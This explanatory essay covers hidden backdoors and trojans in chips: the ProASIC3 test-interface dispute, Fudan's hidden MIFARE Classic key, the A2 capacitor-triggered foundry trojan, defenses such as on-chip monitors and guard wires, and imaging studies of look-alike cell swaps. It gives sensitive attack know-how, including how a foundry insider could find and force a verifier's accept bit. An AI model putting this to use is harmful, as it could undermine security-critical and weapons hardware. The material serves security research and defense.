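According to Skorobogatov's account, last updated in February 2013, Microsemi later reviewed the findings and confirmed that the function was the chips' factory test interface. In March 2013, he still called the function "deliberately inserted" on a poster titled *Silicon scanning reveals hidden backdoors in semiconductor chips*.

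### A backdoor or a test facility

Those two descriptions are compatible. Somebody at Actel deliberately designed a test facility and gave it a well-protected key. It is still disputed whether anyone also meant it as a way around the customer's security.

The researchers wrote that they had proof that the function was inserted deliberately, but could not publish all of it because of a confidentiality agreement. In their talk, they described traces of the function in files that came with Actel's own design software. A rogue factory would have no way to put matching files into the designer's software, so the traces are good evidence that the factory did not secretly add the function. They are only weak evidence of bad intent, because a legitimate test function would leave the same traces.

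The key's strong protection is also ambiguous, because a company would want to protect its key whether it was hiding a backdoor or keeping criminals out of a test port it needed.

Other evidence could separate the two readings, though most of it is inside the company:

| Evidence | What it would suggest | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Factory test programs that use the function on every chip | A real test facility | Microsemi's confirmation, as Skorobogatov reports it |
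| An engineering reason for tests to read out a customer's design | A real test facility | Nothing |
| A list of everyone who held the key | A backdoor, if it includes people with no role in testing | Nothing |
| Internal discussion of the claim that readback was impossible | A backdoor, if staff knew the claim was false and had a reason to hide it | Only the claim itself |
| A case of someone using the key on a customer's chip | A backdoor, if that person worked for or with the maker | No known case |

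The public evidence suggests that a test facility left in place is the more likely explanation. Chip makers commonly build in undocumented test functions, which they need to find out why chips fail. The researchers also had a reason to prefer the more alarming explanation, because they were promoting a patented scanning method and had asked for funding in their letter to officials. But Actel's customers had relied on a statement that the researchers showed to be false, and they were equally exposed whatever the reason for the function.

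Customers who already had the chips in critical equipment could do little, because only a new chip design could remove the problem. Skorobogatov wrote that several such companies had contacted him, and that he had developed protections that made the attack slower and more expensive. Microsemi had already licensed protections against attacks that measure a chip's power use for its next generation of chips, according to eeNews Europe's *microsemi tackles fpga security worries*.

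Later disputes have followed a similar course. In March 2025 the security firm Tarlogic announced a "backdoor" in the ESP32, a popular wireless chip, after finding undocumented commands in it. Tarlogic then withdrew the term, as Espressif (2025), the chip's maker, pointed out.

### One key for every card

The second case concerns MIFARE Classic, a chip design used in many of the cards that open hotel rooms and pay for bus rides. Philips launched it in 1994, and NXP, formerly Philips's chip division, still licenses it. A standard card's memory has 16 sections, and the card's owner, such as a hotel chain, chooses two secret keys for each. A card reader must prove it has the right key before it can read or change a section.

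Researchers broke the design's encryption in 2008, and a series of later attacks needed only a few minutes with a card. Around 2020 Fudan, which makes unlicensed compatible chips, released the FM11RF08S. Fudan described it in the datasheet as a security-improved version, and it stopped every known attack of that kind.

*MIFARE Classic* (Teuwen, 2024) describes how Philippe Teuwen of the French security company Quarkslab found a hidden key to the card. He tried undocumented commands, and the card treated several as login attempts. None of the owner's keys worked with these extra logins, so he suspected that there was another key and guessed that it might be the same in every section of the card. He had just developed an attack for cases where an owner reuses a key, and it produced the hidden key in two minutes.

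The key worked on every FM11RF08S he could test, whatever keys the owner had set. It let him read all the stored data, including data the owner's settings had made unreadable. The card still masked the owner's keys, and he found no way to write to the card with the hidden key alone.

The hidden key did make the owner's keys much easier to calculate, however. Teuwen timed the recovery of all the keys on cards set up in three different ways:

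| How the owner set the 32 keys | Time to recover them all |
|---|---|
| Every key different | 17 minutes |
| The same key used twice within each section | 33 minutes |
| Some keys shared between sections | 40 seconds |

An attacker with those keys can clone the card. A dishonest supplier that recorded 36 bytes from each card before delivery could later recover any of the owner's keys even faster, almost instantly. The records for a million cards would fit in 36 megabytes.

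Fudan's app for checking whether its chips are genuine accepted Teuwen's samples from 2020, so counterfeiting does not explain the hidden access function.

It is debatable how much the hidden key worsened security in practice. Teuwen stresses that MIFARE Classic is broken whichever company makes the card, because anyone with access to a matching reader can recover the keys. But the hidden key let attackers do this without one, and the card was marketed as resistant to attacks on the card alone.

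### An older key and several makers

Teuwen then tried Fudan's previous chip, the FM11RF08, which was on the market by 2007. It had the same function with a different key. When he tested the rest of his collection, the FM11RF08's key also opened some cards with chips from two European makers, NXP and Infineon. The NXP chips were produced between about 1998 and 2001, and the Infineon chip may have been in production from 1996 to 2013.

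He did not establish how three companies came to share a secret key. *Ciphertext only Cryptanalysis on Hardened Mifare Classic Cards* (Meijer and Verdult, 2015) lists Infineon's chip as a licensed product, so it may have inherited the hidden function with the rest of the design. The paper lists Fudan's chip as a clone. If Fudan's engineers copied the original circuit closely enough, they would have copied the function too, perhaps without knowing what it was for.

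That could explain the FM11RF08 but hardly the FM11RF08S, which has a new key, since whoever changed the key presumably knew it existed. By contrast, some NXP chips from 2001 onwards still responded to the extra commands but accepted only the owner's ordinary keys. Fudan therefore seems to have kept the function on purpose in 2020. It could still have been meant for testing, and nothing Teuwen published shows anyone using it against a customer.

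Fudan has apparently made no public response. Quarkslab (2024) urged owners to check their systems, because many had probably bought Fudan chips without realizing it. Teuwen had found the chips in hotels in the United States, Europe and India. In September 2024 he added a third key, for another Fudan chip.

Fudan's card business doesn't seem to have suffered. *复旦微电子* (2026), an interview with a Fudan manager on the Chinese trade site RFID世界网, puts total sales of the FM11 series, which includes the affected chips, at more than 10 billion. It recommends the series for access, transport and campus cards and does not mention the hidden key. Li's *From FPGA to AI* (2025) reports that the US government added Fudan to its list of companies that need special licences to receive American technology, but there is no sign that the card finding was the reason.

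Hotels still often don't know who made the chips they use. In *BREAKMEIFYOUCAN!*, Teuwen and Nye (2026) sampled 74 hospitality cards of a different type, the MIFARE Ultralight C, and found that 35% contained imitation chips. An attacker could recover the full key from any of the imitations in five seconds. These chips were weak because they generated poor random numbers, and there was no sign of a hidden key.

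### Why the approved design is no help

A buyer who wants to check a custom chip has three things to compare: the specification, the design and the finished chip.

If someone at the foundry or mask shop adds, removes or swaps something during fabrication, the chip will differ from its layout, and an inspector who has the layout can in principle find the difference by photographing the silicon. A hidden function added during design departs from the specification but is part of the layout. The foundry reproduces it faithfully, so the comparison finds no difference, even though the chip contains a way around its own security.

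Suppose the designer of an authorization component adds a second public key, so that the component accepts orders signed by either the commander or the designer. The component still accepts valid orders and rejects forged ones, as the specification requires. Engineers find no fault in simulation because they check only that the design does what they asked for. To find the second key, they would have to check whether the design does anything else.

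An extra public key would be harder to expose than the hidden access functions in the ProASIC3 and the Fudan card. Each of those chips contained the secret that unlocked it, so outsiders could extract the secret and show that it worked. An investigator who found the extra public key could show that it was there, but only the designer could sign an order to match it.

Skorobogatov, Woods and Teuwen found the functions by trying undocumented commands, without the makers' design files, so outsiders can sometimes find functions added during design. The method worked because the chips reacted to those commands before receiving the right key. A designer could hide a function from this method by making the chip behave normally until it received the full key.

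The more dependable approach is for people who did not write the design to read it and account for every part, including blocks bought from other firms. That is possible for a custom chip if the contract gives the buyer the source files. Buyers of an FPGA or a COTS part usually get only the documentation, and the documentation for both of these chips left out the access function.

Buyers can also limit the damage from a hidden function they cannot rule out. According to Mark Currie, another commenter on Schneier's blog, designers of cryptographic equipment generally assume that every chip has a maker's test backdoor, so they seal the chips in an enclosure that detects tampering and can erase the secrets inside. A weapon's designers could do the same, and leave the test port disconnected from everything else on board. They would then be unable to update the chip in the field, which might be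 acceptable for a part that only checks signatures.

Another option is to use chips from several makers and require their outputs to match, but chips from different makers can share a hidden key. A buyer who had mixed cards from NXP, Infineon and Fudan could have ended up with the older card key in all three.

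## A one-gate trojan added during fabrication: the A2 experiment

The hidden functions in the ProASIC3 and the Fudan card were part of those chips' designs, but a trojan can also be added to a clean design during fabrication. *A2*, a 2016 paper by Yang, Hicks and colleagues, describes a working processor with a trojan that someone at the foundry could have added using as little as one extra gate.

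"A2: Analog Malicious Hardware" assumes that the chip's designers made no mistakes and that the people who drew the layout are honest. The attacker works at the foundry and sees only the layout, in which nothing has a meaningful name. The attacker can't enlarge the chip or move its existing parts, and doesn't know which tests the customer will run on the finished chips.

However, the attacker can add circuits in the gaps between standard cells. These cells typically cover only 60% to 70% of a chip's area because the wiring needs room. Layout software fills the gaps with dummy cells, which a foundry worker can remove without changing how the chip works.

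### A counter made from a capacitor

A trojan can hide its trigger by counting how often a wire switches between 0 and 1. It monitors a wire that rarely switches, and acts once the wire has switched many times in quick succession. A digital counter has to store the count, increase it, compare it with a limit and reset it when the switching stops, which takes hundreds of gates in conventional designs. Yang and colleagues made a compact digital version of their trojan for comparison, and it still took 91 cells.

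A2 stores the count as electric charge instead. It uses two capacitors (components that hold charge), one small and one large:

1. While the chosen wire is at 0, the small capacitor charges to the supply voltage.
2. When the wire switches to 1, the small capacitor shares its charge with the large one, and the large one's voltage rises a little.
3. Charge constantly leaks from the large capacitor. If the wire switches only occasionally, the voltage stays near zero.
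4. If the wire switches fast enough, charge arrives faster than it leaks away. Once the voltage passes a threshold, the trojan forces one stored bit to the value the attacker chose.

The leak does the work of the reset circuit. The rise at each switch is

ΔV = C_small / (C_small + C_large) × (V_supply − V),

where V is the large capacitor's voltage just before the switch. If the large capacitor is ten times the size of the small one, each switch closes one-eleventh of the remaining gap to the supply voltage. Ignoring leakage, the voltage after n switches is 1 − (10/11)ⁿ of the supply, which passes one-half at the eighth switch.

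The target bit sits in a flip-flop, a circuit that stores one bit. Flip-flops commonly have an extra input that sets or clears them when the chip starts up. A2 adds a gate to that input, where a slight delay does no harm.

*T-TER* (Trippel, Shin and colleagues, 2019) counts two cells in the trojan, one for the capacitor and one for the logic gate, so "one gate" is a slight undercount. The trigger measures 6.4 by 2 micrometres and takes up about one-thirtieth of the area of the digital version.

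### The test chip

Yang and colleagues had to make real chips to find out whether A2 worked. Digital simulators don't model stored charge, and the circuit simulators that do are too slow to simulate a whole processor.

The researchers used the OR1200, an open-source processor that can run Linux, and had it made in a 65-nanometre process. The trigger took up about six millionths of the chip's area of 2.1 square millimetres.

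The trojan targeted the bit that records whether the processor is running an ordinary program or the operating system, which has full control of the machine. Its trigger was the wire that signals a division by zero. Normal programs almost never divide by zero, but the attacker's program did so 500 times in a row and then checked whether it had gained full control. The researchers also built a two-stage version, which fires only if two wires both switch rapidly. One wire signals signed division and the other unsigned division, so the attacking program alternated between the two kinds of division.

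Both versions worked on all ten chips tested, at six temperatures from −25°C to 100°C. The researchers also measured the triggers separately, in a compact form and in a larger form that leaks less charge:

| Trigger | Switching rate | Average switches needed | Time to fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact | 120 MHz | 7.4 | 0.06 microseconds |
| Compact | 34.3 MHz | 8.4 | 0.24 microseconds |
| Compact | 10.9 MHz | 11.6 | 1.1 microseconds |
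| Low-leakage | 120 MHz | 12.6 | 0.1 microseconds |
| Low-leakage | 9.2 MHz | 11.6 | 1.3 microseconds |
| Low-leakage | 1.9 MHz | 13.5 | 7.2 microseconds |

At 10.9 MHz, the compact trigger failed to fire on two of the ten chips because charge leaked away too fast. After the switching stopped, the compact trigger stayed on for about 1 microsecond and the low-leakage trigger for about 5.

The triggers worked at supply voltages from 0.8 to 1.2 volts, but temperature had a stronger effect. Heat increases leakage, so the trigger needs faster switching to fire on a hot chip. Yang and colleagues point out that an attacker could use this to build a trojan that fires only in the cold. In a weapon, such a trojan could stay inactive throughout testing in a warm laboratory and become usable in the cold at altitude.

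The researchers ran five programs from MiBench, a collection of 31 typical programs for embedded processors, to see whether ordinary software would trigger the trojan. The five covered basic arithmetic, route finding, signal processing, hashing and text search. None triggered either version of the trojan at any of the six temperatures.

Five programs are a small sample of what a general-purpose processor might run, so this is only moderate evidence that A2 would stay hidden in one. A signature verifier does much the same calculation every time, which makes it easier for an attacker to predict which wires will rarely switch.

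### Why ordinary tests miss it

Even at a billion tests a second, finding a simpler trojan that fires on one particular 64-bit input would take centuries, and a verifier is far slower than that. If each signature check took a tenth of a millisecond, one chip could do only 10,000 a second:

| Trigger length | All values at a billion tests a second | All values at 10,000 tests a second |
|---|---|---|
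| 32 bits | 4.3 seconds | 5 days |
| 48 bits | 3.3 days | 890 years |
| 64 bits | 585 years | 58 million years |
| 80 bits | 38 million years | 3.8 trillion years |

An attacker can offset added test machines by lengthening the trigger. A million of the faster machines could cover a 64-bit trigger in about five hours, but making the trigger 20 bits longer would make the search take about a million times as long.

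Some triggers need a sequence of events instead of a single input. *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* (2026) notes that such triggers usually rely on counters or other storage to track progress. The possibilities multiply with each step, so two particular 32-bit inputs in a row are as hard to hit by chance as one particular 64-bit input.

A2 needs a sequence too, and the sequence has to be fast. A tester who somehow tried every input once might never switch the chosen wire quickly enough to fire the trojan. Testing at a reduced clock speed would make the trojan even less likely to fire.

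The tester also has to notice when the trojan activates. Most programs run the same with or without full control of the processor, so a test could trigger A2 on the OR1200 and the chip could still pass. In a verifier, a forced "accept" would be visible only if the signature being tested happened to be invalid.

### From a processor to a verifier

In an authorization component, the obvious target is the single bit that records whether the signature passed. One added gate can force that bit to 1, causing a false accept, or to 0, causing a false refusal.

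The attacker first has to find that bit. Standard software can convert a layout back into a list of gates and connections, which the attacker can simulate. Yang and colleagues worked from a list without meaningful names and found their target by running test programs that made the bit change at known moments. Someone attacking a verifier could feed the simulation valid and invalid signatures and look for a bit that changes with the result.

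Yang and colleagues had an easier job than a real attacker would, though, because they chose a processor with a public design and generated the list of gates themselves. A military chip's design would probably be secret, even if it used a published signature method.

In *Hardware Trojan Insertion in Finalized Layouts*, Perez and Pagliarini (2021) tested more of what the foundry worker would have to do. They added trojans to four encryption circuits in a finished 65-nanometre layout, using a feature of ordinary design software meant for late corrections. The trojans were digital and leaked secret keys through the chip's power use. The whole attack took a little over an hour and worked on every sample tested. Perez and Pagliarini assume that an insider can recognize an encryption circuit by its regular structure, without understanding the rest of the chip. A verifier's arithmetic circuits may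 be just as easy to recognize.

An FPGA gives much better protection against this step, because its foundry can't know which flip-flop will hold the accept bit.

Timing is another difficulty, because A2's trigger stays on for only a few microseconds after the switching stops. If the component writes the real result into the accept bit after the trigger turns off, the real result overwrites the forged one. The attacker therefore has to fire the trojan at the end of the check or attach it to a later flip-flop that drives the "enable" wire.

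The hardest part is probably delivering the trigger to a weapon in the field. The attacker could run a program on the OR1200, but a verifier doesn't run outsiders' programs, so an attacker at a distance can usually only send it messages. Yang and colleagues fired triggers at switching rates as low as 0.46 MHz, or 460,000 switches a second. If the attacker chose a wire that switched once for each malformed order, the weapon would have to receive and process hundreds of thousands of malformed orders a second.

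The attacker would instead need a wire that one specially written message could switch many times while the component processed it. A verifier may well contain such a wire, but the A2 experiment doesn't show that it does. Yang and colleagues say they did not explore cases where the attacker has less control, such as a trojan in a radar that fires when the radar detects a certain type of aircraft. They expect such attacks would work, perhaps with adjustments to the trigger.

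A digital trigger that recognizes one secret value in a message would be easier to activate, since a single radio transmission could be enough. It would need many more gates, but an attacker who found enough empty space on the chip might still prefer it to A2.

Trojans can also be triggered by physical signals. *SenTrojan* describes trojans in 14 sensors that respond to laser light, sound, ultrasound or radio waves, so an attacker needs no access to the software. They were prototypes built on circuit boards, and they corrupted the sensors' own readings. They activated in 82% to 100% of trials, and the one in a microphone could be triggered from up to 5.1 metres away. At that range, they would be more useful to a saboteur standing beside a weapon than to an enemy trying to stop one in flight.

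A2 shows that a foundry attack is possible, but not that it is likely. One view in the US defense debate is that wafer fabrication is the least risky stage of production.

### Earlier trojans

In 2008, before the A2 experiment, a team at the University of Illinois modified a processor's design, adding circuits that gave an attacker control of the machine. That attack requires access to the design, and a reviewer who reads it closely enough could find the added circuits.

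The first trojan designed to be added at the foundry used about 100 gates to leak an encryption key through the chip's power consumption. It was always on, which made it easier to detect, and the attacker needed physical access to the device to read the key.

Becker and colleagues took a different approach in 2013 with dopant-level trojans. Dopants are small amounts of other elements that chip makers add to silicon to control how it conducts electricity. By changing the dopants in selected transistors, an attacker can permanently fix a gate's input at 0 or 1 without adding any gates or wires to the chip.

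Dopant-level trojans are hard to see but also hard to control. The attacker can only modify circuits that are already there, which leaves little room for a sophisticated trigger. If someone used one to fix a verifier's accept bit at 1, the chip would fail the first test with a forged signature. A later variant takes effect only when the supply voltage dips, but the attacker then needs access to the power supply.

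An inspector can find the altered dopants by stripping the chip down to its lowest layers and photographing it with an electron microscope. Yang and colleagues cite an estimate that this costs 16 times as much as stopping at the metal wiring. A2 is easier to see than a dopant-level trojan because it adds a cell and some wires, but its trigger makes it much harder to find by testing. Yang and colleagues considered this a good trade for the attacker, because every chip is tested and very few go under an electron microscope.

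### Defenses against A2

In *R2D2* (2018), Hou, He and colleagues proposed an on-chip monitor that counts how often selected wires switch. They simulated an A2-like trojan in an ARM-compatible processor, where it fired after 9 microseconds of rapid switching. With the monitor on, the monitor raised an alarm first and the trojan never fired. They also had a chip made with both the trojan and the monitor.

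The designer has to guess which wires to monitor, and set limits that catch attacks without raising constant false alarms. Trippel and colleagues raise the more serious objection that the foundry also makes the monitor. An attacker who can add a trojan may also be able to disable the monitor, and the customer would have no way to tell.

Other methods search the circuit description for suspicious capacitors. In *Revisiting Capacitor-Based Trojan Design* (2019), Bidmeshki, Subramani and Makris simulated five other ways to arrange A2's capacitors, and all five worked as triggers. A search method based on A2's original arrangement missed all five. One of them spreads the switching over several wires, so it might also stay below an R2D2 monitor's limits.

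Information-flow tracking depends less on the trojan's exact shape. As Antonopoulos, Kapatsori and Makris explain in *Security and Trust in the Analog/Mixed-Signal/RF Domain* (2017), engineers label the sensitive signals, and software follows the labels through the transistors and tries to prove that no sensitive information reaches an output where it doesn't belong. According to Bidmeshki and colleagues, the method can catch capacitor triggers if the engineers label the signals properly, but it may also flag harmless circuits. *SPICED* (2024) uses language models to look for analog trojans in circuit descriptions.

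These searches help if someone adds the trojan during design, but not if the foundry worker in the A2 scenario adds it, because then the trojan isn't in the design description being searched.

Attackers also have new options. *SPICED* describes DELTA, a successor to A2 that generates its own brief pulses and can attach to any wire, so an attacker doesn't need to find one that rarely switches. *LATENT* (2025) uses a language model to insert analog trojans into circuit designs.

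A customer could also split production between two factories, with an untrusted foundry making the transistors and a trusted one adding some of the wiring. Yang and colleagues doubt this would stop A2. The untrusted foundry would still make the target flip-flop, and other researchers have worked out up to 96% of the missing connections from how layout software places cells. Splitting production at the lowest layer of wiring might work, but the trusted factory would then have to produce extremely fine wiring.

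A more practical approach is to make the layout harder to alter. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019) identifies the hardest parts of adding a trojan as finding empty space for it and connecting it to an important wire. Designers can try to prevent either step.

Filling all the empty space is impractical because the wiring needs room. Trippel and colleagues found that A2 still fitted even with 95% of the space filled. In *A Zero-overhead Flow for Security Closure*, Eslami, Johara and colleagues (2025) instead break up the larger gaps by moving nearby cells into them. This removed every gap of 20 or more consecutive sites (the smallest units of space for a cell) from twelve test circuits, with almost no loss of speed or increase in power or area.

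That threshold is too loose to stop A2. According to Trippel and colleagues, A2's two cells take up 20 sites in total and can go anywhere on the chip, so they could fit into two smaller gaps. An attacker with more freedom than Yang and colleagues assumed might also move the cells back. Eslami and colleagues raise this objection to a rival method.

Trippel and colleagues concentrate on the trojan's connection to the circuit. Their software surrounds each important wire with guard wires, so that an attacker can't attach anything to it without disturbing the guard wires. In their test layouts at 45 nanometres, the guard wires covered every exposed surface of the chosen wires, and power and timing overheads were below 1%. The method works best when only a few wires matter, so it suits a verifier's accept bit, though the designer would also need to protect the wires that feed into that bit.

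The guard wires help only if someone checks them on the finished chip. A simple electrical test would show that one was missing, but an attacker could instead bend one slightly out of the way. Detecting the bend requires sending very short pulses down the guard wire and timing the reflections to within a few millionths of a billionth of a second. In simulation, 24 measurements were enough to detect the smallest such change with 99% confidence. Trippel and colleagues did not test this method on a fabricated chip.

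Guard wires and filled gaps also work only against attackers who add something, so they would not stop the 2026 backdoor made by swapping cells.

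## Looking for trojans by imaging the chip: four chips, two studies

Comparing photographs of a chip with its layout can reveal cells that the foundry added or swapped. Researchers in Germany and Belgium tried this on four chips in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023) and found nearly every change. Some of them reused the photographs in a 2026 study, which showed how a careful attacker could get past the inspection and how designers could prevent that with little overhead.

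The method suits custom authorization chips but not COTS parts, because buyers of custom chips can have the layout. It also can't check the logic a buyer loads onto an FPGA, because the cells look the same whatever that logic is.

### Photographing a chip from behind

A chip's standard cells lie at the bottom, under many layers of wiring. Removing the wiring layer by layer to reach them is slow and expensive. Puschner and colleagues instead ground into the silicon from the back with a computer-controlled mill, etched it further with choline hydroxide, and photographed the underside of the cells with a scanning electron microscope.

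The most useful features in these images are the vias, small vertical pieces of metal that connect a cell to the wiring above it. They appear as bright dots, and most types of cell have a distinctive pattern of dots.

Each image covers only a tiny area. The picture of one chip consists of 4,225 microscope images, according to CASA's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*, a press release from the research cluster behind the study. The images overlap by 10% so that software can stitch them together. The comparison then works like this:

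1. Software flips, rotates and stretches the layout to fit the picture. Stitching errors turn the rectangular chip into a slight trapezoid, so a simple overlay would drift out of line.
2. It cuts the picture into single cells, using the layout to find where each one should be and what type it should be.
3. Where the layout has a filler cell, the software looks for vias. Fillers contain essentially nothing, so vias suggest that someone has put logic there.
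4. Where the layout has a working cell, the software compares the image with one of another cell of the same type on the same chip. If the two differ too much, it flags the cell.
5. A person looks at the flagged cells.

The inspector needs no golden chip because the comparison images in step 4 come from the chip under inspection. The layout supplies only the position and type of each cell. The comparison works as long as most cells of each type are genuine.

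### The 2023 contest

A "red team" made the changes, and a "blue team" had to find them without knowing what or where they were. Nobody can add a trojan to a finished chip, so the red team altered the layouts instead. Thorben Moos had designed the four chips during his doctorate and already had them back from the factory. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that he then edited his design files so that they no longer matched the chips. The blue team faced the same problem as if the chips had been altered and the layouts left unchanged.

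The red team made ten changes per chip at random positions. Four replaced a filler cell with a logic cell, and six replaced one logic cell with another. Across the four chips, the blue team was looking for 40 changes among 3.4 million cells.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
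| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Microscope time | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |
| Computing time | 2 hours | 3 hours | 5 hours | 4 hours |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes. All three misses were replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip.

There were 517 false alarms, about one for every 6,600 cells, and a person can check each one by eye. Dust and debris caused 161 of them. On the 28-nanometre chip, a single speck or hair can cover a whole row of cells, so researchers at Ruhr University Bochum expect better results in a clean room.

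The team's published code, emsec's *ChipSuite*, runs on a laptop, although the images take up more than 300 gigabytes. The microscope is the expensive part. Steffen Becker, one of the researchers, told COMPAMED, a trade fair for medical technology suppliers, that a better one would cost millions. He thought the procedure was worth the trouble only when there was already concrete suspicion.

That may be right for most products, but an authorization component justifies more spending, and imaging all four chips took only 146 hours of microscope time in total. A military buyer could afford to photograph a few chips from every batch without waiting for a reason to suspect them.

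The results for added cells are the most encouraging. A2 fits into the gaps between working cells, so a comparison like this would probably expose it, however rare its trigger is. But nobody in the contest tested that, and A2's capacitor is not an ordinary logic cell.

The results for replaced cells are harder to interpret because there were so few of them. Missing three out of six is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from 12% to 88%. Even finding all 18 on the three larger chips is compatible with a true miss rate as high as 15%.

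The red team also picked its replacements at random. The replacements did not have to do anything useful for an attacker, and many looked quite different from the originals. A real attacker could study the cell library and choose a replacement that looked like the original.

### Whether better photographs would help

The 28-nanometre images were noisier than the others, so the first team suggested using a better microscope or better software. Dorschel and colleagues wanted to know whether the images were the problem, because even a perfect image cannot distinguish two cells that look the same.

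They first worked out what each type of cell looks like without noise. They lined up 50 images of each type and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them. If the software detects a particular via in 80% of images and its errors are independent, the chance of missing that via in half or more of 50 images is about two in a million. Bright specks that aren't vias also disappear, because they rarely turn up in the same place twice.

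Next they compared different types of cell by the positions of their vias:

similarity = via positions the two cells share / all distinct via positions in the two cells.

Two versions of an OR gate, for example, have 16 distinct via positions between them and share 12, so their similarity is 12/16 = 0.75. A score of 1 means every via matches. Dorschel and colleagues scored only pairs of cells with the same width and different functions, since a replacement cell of another width wouldn't fit and one with the same function wouldn't change anything.

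The average similarity was between 0.35 and 0.37 on the three older chips and 0.5 on the 28-nanometre chip, so the cells themselves are harder to tell apart at 28 nanometres. There was only one library at each node, which makes it less certain that the difference comes from the node rather than the library. Dorschel and colleagues expect even smaller nodes to be worse but had no images to test this.

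### The contest again, with a new method

The same measure can also find swapped cells. The 2023 software checked whether a cell looked enough like its supposed type, so a dirty image could trigger an alarm. The new software flags a cell only if another type fits it clearly better. Dust tends to make a cell look less like every type, so it causes fewer alarms with the new software.

Dorschel and colleagues ran this on the replaced cells from the 2023 contest:

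| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed in 2023 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Missed in 2026 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| False alarms in 2023 | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| False alarms in 2026 | 30 | more than 5,000 | 16 | 91 |

The new method missed nothing, and it cut the false alarms at 28 nanometres by almost three-quarters. (Dorschel and colleagues write that it reduced false alarms on three of the four chips, but their own results show a reduction on only two.)

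The software performed much worse on the 65-nanometre chip because it mistook bright blemishes in the images for vias. At ten seconds each, 5,000 false alarms would take a person about 14 hours to check. The older method handled that chip well because it compares whole images instead of only the dots. Dorschel and colleagues recommend using both methods.

The perfect score is weaker evidence than the original result. The 2026 work was not a blind contest, since three of its researchers, including Moos, had taken part in the first study. It also used the same 24 replacements, so it shows that the three changes missed in the first study were detectable, but not how well the method would detect new ones.

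All the processing ran on a laptop. The slowest step was finding the vias on the 28-nanometre chip, which took 20 hours. People spent two to four hours per chip checking the results, and most of that work is needed only once for each cell library.

### Cells with opposite functions that look the same

The more troubling result concerns swaps that the 2023 red team didn't make. Every library contained cells that do different things but look identical or almost identical from behind:

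| Node | Pairs with identical via positions | What the closest pairs do |
|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 1 | XOR and XNOR |
| 65 nm | None, but the closest pair scores 0.97 | XOR and XNOR |
| 40 nm | 1 | Constant 1 and constant 0 |
| 28 nm | 5 | Four pairs of buffer and inverter, one of XOR and XNOR |

In nearly every case, the two cells give opposite outputs. An XOR gate outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, and an XNOR gate outputs 1 when they match. A buffer passes a signal on unchanged, and an inverter turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0.

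When Dorschel and colleagues simulated swaps within the identical pairs, their software failed to detect them reliably. The nine cell types in the five identical pairs at 28 nanometres account for only about 9,600 of the chip's 1.47 million cells, but an attacker may need to change just a few.

A sharper photograph from behind would not solve this, because the vias are in the same places. Photographing the lowest layer of wiring from the front might separate some similar pairs, but probably not the XOR and XNOR gates at 90 nanometres, whose contacts also match. Microscope techniques that show doping might separate the pairs, but Dorschel and colleagues expect covering a whole chip this way to be extremely costly.

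Cells may be easier to tell apart in other libraries. Dorschel and colleagues cite a study of a 55-nanometre library that found no two cells with identical via patterns, although many cells looked similar.

### A backdoor made of look-alike cells

To show that the look-alikes matter, Dorschel and colleagues used them to build a backdoor into Ibex, an open-source processor. Like the A2 test chip, Ibex distinguishes between ordinary programs and the software that controls the machine. Part of its circuit checks whether a program has permission for the operation it attempts. The researchers swapped a few gates in that part for their opposites, so the check always passed.

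This took three swaps in a 65-nanometre layout and two in a 28-nanometre one. No wires had to move, because each new cell's connections were in the same places as the old cell's.

The researchers produced complete layouts for these chips and confirmed by simulation that the circuits worked. The layouts passed the usual checks for manufacturing, but the researchers never had the chips made. Because the layouts used the same libraries as the four contest chips, they could tell from the existing photographs what an inspector would see.

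The case is stronger at 28 nanometres, where some pairs of cells are identical. At 65 nanometres no pair is identical. There, the new method missed about half of the swapped cells in two of the ten closest pairs, and roughly a fifth or fewer in the other eight. If three swaps each had an independent 50% chance of escaping notice, all three would escape only one time in eight. However, the inspector would have to pick out any swap the method flagged from thousands of false alarms.

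An authorization component also makes a final yes-or-no decision, so a few swapped gates could make it accept every order. But this backdoor has no trigger, so the first test with a forged signature would expose it, as it would a dopant-level trojan that fixed the accept bit at 1. Dorschel and colleagues acknowledge that hiding the backdoor until it was triggered would take many more swaps and much more skill.

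Photographs and electrical tests therefore catch different kinds of trojans. Two swapped gates may be invisible in a photograph, but they change the chip's behavior all the time, so electrical tests can catch them. A trojan with a rare trigger can pass every electrical test, but it needs extra circuitry or many swaps, which give the inspector more to find in the photographs. To get past both inspections, an attacker would have to build the trigger entirely out of look-alike cells. Nobody has demonstrated this, though neither study proves it impossible.

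### Leaving the look-alikes out

Designers can fix this by avoiding the problem cells. Design software already lets them exclude cell types, and most logic can be built in several ways. Dorschel and colleagues redesigned the 28-nanometre Ibex without the nine cell types in the identical pairs. The chip's area grew by 0.013%, and the effects on timing and power were below 0.05%.

The foundry still has the barred cells and can still put an inverter on the chip. But the design no longer contains any buffers that look like this inverter, so the inverter has to replace something that looks different. The inspector's software then has a good chance of finding it.

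The designer has to find the look-alikes only once for each library. If the foundry provides detailed drawings of its cells, software can compare the via positions without photographing a chip. Dorschel and colleagues ask foundries to ensure that no two cell types in future libraries share a via pattern.

This precaution is easy to justify for an authorization component. Checking signatures doesn't require the newest technology, so the designer could also choose an older node, where the cells are easier to distinguish. The designer would still have to bar the identical pair of cells in the 90-nanometre library.

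### What a few chips reveal about a batch

The inspection destroys the chip, so what matters is how much the photographs reveal about the chips that remain.

They can reveal a great deal if the attacker altered the mask. A mask prints the same pattern on wafer after wafer, so an altered mask puts the same trojan into every batch it prints. This is very different from a lot of counterfeits, where the bad chips may be a small minority. COMPAMED's interview with Becker makes the same argument, that a few randomly chosen chips can rule out a trojan in the batch with high probability. (One mask may hold several copies of a small chip, so the buyer should sample every position on it.)

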